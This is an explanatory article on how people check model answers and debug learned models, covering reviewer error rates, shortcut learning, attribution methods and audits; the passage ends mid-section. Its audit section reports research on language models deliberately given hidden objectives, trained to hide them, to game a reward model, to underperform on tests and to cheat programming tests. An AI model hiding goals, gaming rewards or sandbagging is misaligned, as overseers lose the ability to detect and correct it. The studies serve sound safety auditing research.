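# How people debug learned models and check their answers

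## Checking answers and repairing models: the basic ideas

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals use such programs to read X-rays, border agencies use them to match faces, and software companies use them to write code. Because these programs make mistakes, people repair them when they discover that a program has learned the wrong thing. People also check individual answers and decide whether to use them. Both activities are forms of what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call human oversight, the means by which people monitor, validate or override an automated system. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Measuring its reliability requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

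### Learner, model, label and verdict

The running example is a program that takes in a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that it shows pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built several such programs in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems.

A learner is a program that builds a model from data or feedback. Here the learner compared its prediction for each training image with the recorded answer and adjusted millions of internal numbers to shrink the difference. The finished model is a fixed procedure that turns a new image into a probability.

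A label is an answer that a person produces for an input without seeing the model's answer. A radiologist who studies an X-ray and writes "pneumonia" has produced a label. With very large archives, researchers often have to obtain labels less directly. For one of the three hospital systems, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 radiology reports by hand, then trained a text-processing program on them to infer labels for the remaining reports.

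A verdict is a person's decision to accept or reject an answer that the model has proposed. The same radiologist gives a verdict when the screen already shows "pneumonia, 83%" and the task is to sign it off or send it back. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) collected both kinds of judgement from the same people. Twelve experts first scored twelve teaching videos on ten qualities without AI. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasoning for each quality and rated how far they agreed. Their first-round scores are labels. The researchers turned the agreement ratings into verdicts by setting a cutoff between agreeing and disagreeing.

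### Three kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is a mismatch between what users need and what a learner can represent or was trained to do. The mismatch can come from the class of models available to the learner, the target it trains towards, or the data. More data of the same kind, the usual remedy for a weak model, does not fix a misspecified one.

The model class is the set of all models that a learner could produce, and it may not contain a correct one. For example, a model that receives X-rays one at a time cannot learn to recognise a shadow that matters only because it has grown since last year, however many images it trains on. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which deals with statistical programs written by language models, describes a program that assumes measurement errors follow a bell curve, while the actual data contain outliers far more extreme than a bell curve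 allows. The code is a faithful and standard version of what the user asked for, so a competent programmer who reads it without the data will find nothing to correct. Fixing the program requires replacing the bell curve with a distribution that allows for extreme values.

A wrong training target is harder to notice, because the model may match it very well. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, trained a model to detect arthritis of the knee from the labels in a public repository. They had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists regrade 50 of the repository's X-rays. Of the 25 knees that the repository listed as healthy, the panel placed 14 in an indeterminate grade and five in the diseased range. Of the 25 listed as diseased, it placed nine in the indeterminate grade and none among the healthy. A model trained on such labels learns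 to predict what the repository would record, which may not be what a doctor wants to know. The panel's grades are not definitive either. Its members agreed only weakly before they discussed the images, and they graded more severely overall, so part of the gap may come from a difference between two groups of readers.

Finally, the data may contain a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks could also tell from the image alone which of these two hospitals it came from, more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a healthy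 one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To test the explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When one hospital's disease rate was ten times the other's, the model scored higher on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. Adding more images from the same two hospitals, with the same imbalance, would only have strengthened the shortcut.

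Medical devices can act as shortcuts too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients already diagnosed with the condition show a drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own test of MedCLIP, a model that combines medical images and text, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of a drain shortcut in how the model's confidence rose from layer to layer, although errors in the drain annotations make the comparison less certain. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, is a common aid in looking for shortcuts. For an X-ray, the scores are usually shown as a coloured heat map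 over the image.

### Repairing a model and rejecting one answer

Suppose the model reports a collapsed lung in a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded but whose drain is still in place. This image is a counterexample to the rule "a drain means a collapsed lung". A counterexample is an input on which a proposed rule or model gives the wrong answer. The radiologist can reject the answer, which corrects this patient's record but doesn't change the model. The next patient with a drain and a healthy lung will probably get the same wrong result, and someone will have to catch the error again.

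Repair changes the model itself. The *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) considers a case where 80% of the training images with a collapsed lung contain a tube, and recommends adding many normal X-rays with tubes so that a tube no longer predicts a collapsed lung. Retraining on the new mixture can change any of the model's future answers, including those for images without tubes and those it used to get right. A repair therefore needs testing on far more than the case that prompted it, while rejecting an answer only requires judging that one case correctly.

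Developers can train a model on users' approvals and rejections, so a decision about one answer may later repair or damage the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training treats those approvals as success, and the system drifts towards output that is easy to approve. They do not measure this risk.

### Rates for a reviewer

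The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. An escaped error is a wrong answer that passes the check and goes into use.

Computing any of these requires knowing which answers are wrong, and that knowledge can be unreliable. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students grade the knee X-rays with and without the model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when judged by the repository's labels. When judged by the panel's grades, on the 27 images the panel considered clear, their accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many researchers avoid part of this problem by planting errors themselves.

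A catch rate is also easy to misread on its own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewing systems on them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have ranked high just by flagging more passages, whether or not they contained errors. The catch rate also depends on the software being checked. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who check the matches made by face-recognition software. Stricter settings left fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a smaller share of them, because the remaining ones were harder to spot.

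A silent defect is an error that triggers no visible warning, such as a crash, and passes the available automatic tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct output, visible failures or silent defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed a silent defect. When a model misreads an X-ray, the defect is nearly always silent, because a wrong probability looks the same as a right one.

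Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whether the answer was right or wrong. The reviewer rejects wrong answers only as often as right ones, so the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate. For a person who accepts everything, both rates are zero. Someone who rejects every tenth answer to look diligent is also rubber-stamping, with both rates at about 10%. A reasonable number of rejections is therefore weak evidence of real checking, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against reading a high correction rate as good oversight.

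Automation bias, a related but separate idea, is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a person to overlook a problem that the machine missed, or to accept a false suggestion. It comes in degrees, so a reviewer who relies on the machine may still catch some of its errors.

### A worked example: 1,000 answers

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A radiologist reviews them all with a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and so rejects 20 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Of the 885 answers that remain, 30 are wrong. The review has lowered the share of wrong answers in use from 5% to 3.4%, but roughly five in six of the 115 rejected answers were right.

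These figures depend both on how well the radiologist can tell a wrong answer from a right one and on how much doubt it takes before the radiologist rejects an answer. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In this theory, every answer leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers tend to leave more than right ones, but each group spreads out in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap a good deal. The reviewer rejects any answer that raises suspicion above a certain threshold. The sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those centres to the threshold.

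d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The radiologist therefore has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. The positive c means a reluctance to reject. Rubber-stamping corresponds to a d′ of zero, wherever the line is. (Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so researchers usually add half a case to the counts.)

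The table compares the radiologist with three other invented reviewers of the same 1,000 answers. One has almost the same d′ as the radiologist and a c of zero.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors | Agreement with the machine | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 40% | 10% | 30 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Same ability, readier to reject | 70% | 30% | 15 | 68% | 70% |
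| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 100% | 95% |
| Rejects 115 answers at random | 11.5% | 11.5% | about 44 | 88.5% | about 85% |

The reviewer who never looked at an image has the highest overall accuracy (the share of correct verdicts), and the reviewer who lets the fewest errors through has the lowest. This is because 95% of the machine's answers were right, so only 50 of the 1,000 verdicts show how well a reviewer catches errors. Agreement with the machine is no better as a guide, since the radiologist and the person who rejects at random both agree with it 88.5% of the time.

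Which line is best depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If only the harm from mistakes counts, a reviewer should reject an answer when a wrong answer would produce that level of suspicion at least R times as often as a right one. R is the ratio of right to wrong answers, here 19, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of an escaped error. The radiologist's line corresponds to an R of about 2.2, so it is best if an escaped error does nearly nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If an escaped error does nineteen times as much harm, the line used by the reviewer with a c of zero is best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same reasoning to define over-reliance as a line too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

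Real reviewers can perform much like the invented radiologist. When Dong and colleagues planted 26 wrong scores among an AI judge's ratings, their experts caught 44% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The catch rate in routine work may well be lower, because planted errors were much more common in this study than one in twenty and the experts had been warned that the AI could be wrong.

Other reviewers err in the opposite direction, rejecting too much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled 41,809 decisions from ten datasets, including ones on diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When people's own first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but also rejected right advice 66% of the time. Those rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong readiness to reject, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how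 well people could tell wrong advice from right.

The decision threshold can also shift while the usual score stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly with and without AI recommendations, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before they declared a theme present. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift in the opposite direction in language models acting as reviewers. As the account attached to each proposed answer grew more detailed, the catch rate across five models stayed between 99% and 100%, while the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

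## How people discover that a model has learned the wrong thing

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass every test its developers run, because the test data usually contain the same shortcut, as they did for the pneumonia networks. To find such a fault, a person needs evidence of it and must draw the correct conclusion about the model from that evidence. The evidence may be a plot of the model's errors, a collection of inputs it gets wrong, a heat map of what influenced an answer, or the record of a long investigation. In several of the studies below, the investigators had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none at all.

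### Plots of a model's errors

Statisticians have long checked their models by eye, mostly in regression, where a model predicts a number. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area. The analyst plots each house's residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted one, against its predicted price. If the model is right, the points form a shapeless band around zero. A U-shape or a fan shape is a sign of misspecification. The U-shape indicates that the true relationship is curved while the model fits a straight line. The fan shape indicates that the errors grow with the price, so a single margin of error for all houses is wrong.

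But people also see shapes in random scatter. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a check based on the police lineup. A computer simulates 19 data sets for which the fitted model is correct, draws the residual plot of each, and puts the real plot at a random position among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different from the rest. If the model is right, the real plot is just one more random draw, so the viewer has a 1/20 chance of picking it. Picking the real plot is therefore evidence against the model at the conventional 5% level.

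More viewers can make the evidence stronger. If K people look independently and k of them pick the real plot, the probability of at least that many lucky picks is

P = Σ (from j = k to K) C(K, j) × (1/20)^j × (19/20)^(K − j)

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of K. Two correct picks among three viewers have a probability of about 0.7%, and three out of three have a probability of 1 in 8,000. An analyst who works alone can take the test only once, because after the first look the real plot is familiar.

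Someone looking at a plot can notice a fault without knowing in advance what kind to look for. An analyst choosing a formal test has to know this, because the test computes one number that responds mainly to one kind of fault, such as a missing curve. Buja and colleagues call it a "missed discovery" when an analyst runs the planned tests and never becomes aware of a structure that a plot would have revealed.

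Li, Cook and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023). They recruited 443 people online and collected 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. Some lineups contained only decoys, so the researchers could adjust for what people pick when there is nothing to find. The rest came from models the researchers had deliberately made wrong, by leaving out a curve or letting the spread of the errors vary. In the main comparison, eleven people judged each lineup. The formal test rejected 69% of the models with a missing curve, and the viewers together rejected 32%. For uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. The viewers rejected only one model that the formal test had passed.

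Every model in this comparison was wrong, so the viewers missed more faulty models than the formal tests did. Li and colleagues still count the result in the viewers' favour, because they consider the formal tests too sensitive to faults that make no practical difference. On their scale of fault strength, the test for a missing curve starts to reject at about 2 and the viewers at about 3.25, and Li and colleagues judge that the curve becomes a problem at 3 to 3.5. But they made that judgement by looking at example plots, which is close to grading the viewers by the viewers' own standard. They did not measure whether the fainter faults led to worse predictions or wrong conclusions, and a faint curve might matter a great deal in a model that sets drug doses.

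When the researchers made the formal tests stricter, the tests rejected fewer models but never fully agreed with the viewers, so the viewers were not just applying a higher threshold to the same evidence. Some of the difference is an advantage of looking. The test for a missing curve, at its usual setting, lost much of its power on a curve with many bends, and a lineup has no such setting to get wrong. Human vision also has a quirk that explains some of the difference, since viewers noticed a fan that opened in one direction slightly more often than its equally strong mirror image.

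Showing each plot to eleven viewers takes a lot of labour. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a neural network that learned from 80,000 simulated plots to estimate how far a regression model is from correct. On the plots from the human experiment, its decisions matched those of the formal tests in 86% of the cases with uneven spread and 80% of those with a missing curve, but matched the viewers' decisions in only 68% and 67%. The network saves the work of a lineup, but it doesn't reproduce what people see. In *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2026) turned it into public software and gave an example in which the residuals spell out a sentence. The standard test for curvature misses this pattern, although tests for two other faults catch it. The network detects a strong pattern, but a person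 has to look at the plot to see that it is writing.

All of these methods examine the errors a model makes on the data at hand, but a shortcut causes few errors there. To find a shortcut, people need inputs on which it fails.

### Hunting for failures

One way to find inputs that a model gets wrong is to pay people for them. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as pages with hate speech that it would classify as safe for advertisers. The reward grew with the size of the model's error, so confident mistakes paid the most. These mistakes are hard to find in other ways because developers usually start by checking cases where the model has low confidence. The workers found more errors than standard sampling did, and many more confident ones. The errors they found also tended to form coherent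 groups, which suggests that the model had missed whole kinds of page.

Once somebody has confirmed the right answer for a counterexample, there is little doubt that the model failed on it. But if the model gets 30% of the submitted pages wrong, that figure reflects the hunters' skill, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be a hundredth of it. If the hunters find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is sound, since they may all have tried similar ideas.

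CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a method for testing language software systematically. The tester lists the abilities the software should have, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes three types of test for each. For a program that rates how positive a review is, the first type is a simple case with a known answer, such as "The food was not good". The second changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the city, and checks that the rating stays the same. The third makes a change that should affect the rating only in a known direction. For example, adding "I will never come back" should not make the rating more positive. The tester then uses templates to turn each idea into hundreds of sentences, which makes it possible to measure how often the software fails at each ability instead of relying on a single odd case. In a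 user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

The second and third types need no labels, only a belief about how two answers should relate. They therefore take little effort to write, but the tester still has to think of the ability to test. AdaTest (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) uses a language model to help with this. The person starts with a few tests, the language model proposes similar ones, and the program runs them and puts the likely failures at the top. The person keeps the valid failures and sorts them into topics, which the language model builds on in the next round. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that users found bugs five to ten times as effectively as with earlier tools. But the person now has to judge whether a proposed test is a real failure, and a careless tester can approve a test whose expected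 answer is wrong. Neither user study could measure how many bugs remained, so neither shows what share of all the bugs testers found.

After finding a model's failures, people still have to work out what those failures have in common. Software can help by grouping errors that look alike. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of images, produced by two such tools and a simple baseline, and asked them to hypothesize where an object-detection model performed poorly. The tools helped somewhat more than the baseline, but participants had trouble forming a correct description from a set of images.

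Suppose a group of a model's errors contains twelve photographs in which it missed a pair of skis, all taken at dusk with the skis lying flat. The cause could be the light, the position or both. It could also be neither, if the rest of the data contains many dusk photographs that the model got right. To find out, the person has to collect new photographs that separate these possibilities, including some that the model may get right, even if the description of the failures is already convincing.

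Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a case in which people looked at many of a text classifier's mistakes without noticing serious problems in the data behind them. This was one reason the three researchers developed a tool that shows what an answer depended on.

### Feature attributions

Their tool, LIME, hides random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

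output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the weight wᵢ is that part's score. The parts are words in a text and patches in an image. Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the output.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes the best-known demonstration, which uses photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 images chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned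 snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same images with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

This is good evidence that the explanations helped people name the shortcut. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people tell bad models from good ones, because nobody in the study judged a good model. A student who had become suspicious of everything would have scored just as well. The students also answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without the explanations. The ten examples included a counterexample of each kind, which a developer would not normally have.

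A second experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* compared two classifiers that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One had learned to use email headers and authors' names, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. The other, trained without many of these clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites, so a developer who went by the usual test score would have chosen the worse model. Online workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both models side by side, for at most six posts, and most of them chose the better one without being warned about the shortcut. The explanations showed the clues as words, and people don't need technical training to see that an email header has nothing to do with religion.

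Later studies found less benefit. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's answers and attribution heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model relied on the background of the photographs. Most participants who judged it said that the heat map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with the three attribution methods tested, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on a model's answers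 in a field they know nothing about.

The follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants, only some of whom were warned about possible shortcuts. It also added a control group, which saw only the model's answers, and two kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, such as stripes. The second ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. The table gives the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

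| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model by the same amount. Only people who had a warning and also saw concept scores rated the shortcut model as low as 2, and a concept score for the shortcut exists only if somebody has already thought to test for it.

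These results conflict less with the husky study than they seem to, because the students had to say what the model was using, while the testers had to decide whether to approve it. Many of Adebayo's participants in 2020 noticed that something was off but did not reach a firm decision. Snow is also an especially easy shortcut to spot, since it is large, simple to name and obviously irrelevant to the species.

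Adebayo and colleagues also examined the heat maps without human judges. They took X-rays of children's hands, from which a model estimates the stage of bone development, and pasted a hospital tag onto the images of the youngest group. They then added the tag to images from other groups. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the youngest group, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On images with the tag, the shortcut models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. The sound models' maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though the tag rarely changed those models' answers.

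Such maps can help someone who already suspects that the model relies on the tag. That person can select tagged images, get the scores behind the suspect answer, and check where the tag appears. Someone with no suspicion looks at ordinary images, most of which have no tag for a heat map to highlight. If a tagged image turns up, the tag may light up along with other regions whether or not the model relies on it, and the viewer has no particular reason to pick it out. Some shortcuts also have no clear location. When the researchers blurred the backgrounds instead of adding a tag, none of the attribution methods reliably exposed the shortcut, even to people who knew what to look for.

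Even a confirmed suspicion is worth testing more directly than a heat map allows. Pasting the tag onto images that lack it and counting how many answers change shows whether the tag affects the output. The researchers used this test to decide which of their models had learned the shortcut.

The maps can also be unreliable for technical reasons. LIME hides a patch of an image by filling it with the patch's average colour. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that the average colour of snow is off-white, so the "hidden" patch still looks like snow, and therefore questions the snow explanation for the well-known husky picture. The wolf classifier's answers on the 60 further images still show that it followed the snow. Different methods can also contradict each other. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to a program that detects security flaws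 in code. For the same word, one method gave a positive score, one a negative score and one a score close to zero.

People often compare methods by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. In one example from He and colleagues, deleting the top fifth of the words according to two methods lowered confidence by about 72%, while deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88%. The test failed because code with missing words is unlike anything the model was trained on, and almost any damage disrupts the output. He and colleagues instead plant a known trigger during training and check whether its attribution rises as the model learns it. Some methods tracked the model well by that standard, so the disagreement between methods does not mean that all attributions are worthless.

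Even an accurate attribution describes only one input. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, tested how well a generalisation from one attribution holds. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48 towards a positive rating. A reader might conclude that all words at least as positive as "memorable" score that high. That rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it right 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen the range to anything from −0.01 to 1, from which a reader learns almost nothing about how the model treats positive words.

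### Audits of language models

A chatbot can misbehave in far more ways than a dog-breed classifier, and a fault may appear only with certain users or topics. In an audit, investigators search for a fault without knowing what it is. To test whether audits work, researchers train a model to have a secret fault and let others look for it.

Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained a chatbot on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The chatbot also exploited flaws that it had only read about, which indicated that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from the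 reward model, not just a set of habits.

Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the chatbot messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the chatbot into behaviour that gave clues to the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into components that people can often match to a topic.

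The result fits the idea that access matters, but four teams and one chatbot can't establish it, since the teams also differed in skill and luck. The training data may have helped more than usual, too, because they included documents that described the flaws. A developer whose model picks up a bad objective by accident will have no such documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second 2025 exercise that suggests access matters. In that exercise, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

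People who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

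The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many openings of plain text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The same tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points when the models had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. This supports the suspicion that the document-trained chatbot of 2025 was a fairly easy target.

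Access to a model's internals helped less than the 2025 exercise might suggest. Tools that read or altered internal activity improved results on the easiest models but slightly worsened them on models given the stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to steer the models towards honesty, often made them admit to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

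Investigators again had trouble turning evidence into hypotheses. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a component for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In other cases a hint did lead the investigator to the behaviour. When a tool made one model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found its favouritism towards Anthropic employees in 14 of 16 runs.

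AuditBench measures how often investigators find a model's implanted behaviour under generous conditions. Investigators were not penalized if nine out of ten guesses were wrong, and every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often they would report a fault in a model that has none. An auditor of a real product has to decide whether there is a fault at all. The implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that develop gradually in ordinary training. However, Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of the same tools.

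The catch rate also depends on whether the model really has the planted fault. The researchers had confirmed that all their main models, built on Llama 3.3 70B, showed the intended behaviour more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models, with the smaller Qwen3-14B as the baseline. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour more than half of the time on prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed the baseline's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the margin of error. Seven of the 13 passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the fault may be barely present.

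## Tracing a failure to its source and repairing the model

Once people know that a model fails, they have to decide what to change. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a poor repair, because the faulty part interacts with other parts or the repair introduces a new fault.

### Finding the part to blame

Many systems pass their work along a chain of separately trained components, so a mistake in the output could have started in any of them. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined one such system, which captioned photographs using three components. The visual detector listed words that might apply to the photograph, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, and scored each one. The language model, which had no access to the photograph, turned the words into 500 candidate captions. The reranker compared the candidates with the photograph and chose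 one.

To find out which component was most worth improving, the researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output. For the detector, workers removed wrong words from the list and added missing ones. To simulate a better detector, the researchers fed the corrected list back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual, and had workers rate the new caption. For the language model, workers removed captions that were clumsy or described implausible situations, without seeing the photograph, because the language model did not have it either. For the reranker, workers picked the best of its top ten captions.

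The researchers tested the system on 1,000 photographs. The table shows how many captions workers found satisfactory.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Part of the reranker's lead may come from its place at the end of the chain, because picking the best caption is nearly the same task as rating captions. The figures also measure the gain from a nearly perfect component, which engineers may not be able to build. But all the corrections and ratings cost $1,850, far less than rebuilding a component to see whether it helps.

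Inspecting the errors one by one would not have produced this ranking, because several components can contribute to the same error. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an unlikely sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three could have prevented the error, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

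Entanglement also means that a correct fix can make the result worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers corrected the list, the new caption was less accurate than the old one. The language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead. Across the whole set, when workers corrected only the verbs in the word lists, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the nouns raised it to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting both. The drop with verbs and the small advantage of nouns alone over both could be chance, but individual captions show how correct verbs can do harm. Given the right verb, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

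These corrections could not fix every failure. The detector's vocabulary did not include "guitar", so the system could not name the guitar in one photograph, however well each component worked. This is a misspecification, and fixing it requires a larger vocabulary.

Few practitioners seem to isolate a cause before they act. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine learning systems. They described an imaginary model that recognises rooms for blind users, gave hints of several faults, and asked what the participants would do before releasing it. Only three described testing their explanation of a failure separately, for instance by masking part of an image to see whether the answer changed. Most would apply a correction, retrain the model and check whether the results improved. Apart from heat maps and one common program for monitoring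 training, participants hardly mentioned the debugging tools researchers have developed.

People may work differently on a real model than they say they would on an imaginary one. If they do work the way they say, they can easily draw the wrong conclusion, because retraining changes many things at once and an improvement does not prove that the diagnosis was right. It is also unsafe to conclude from a worse result that the diagnosis was wrong. In the teddy bear example, removing "computer" from the list was correct, but the caption still got worse.

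### Editing a model that people can read

In some models, a person can change a faulty rule directly. One example is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. For a patient with pneumonia, such a model might calculate

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

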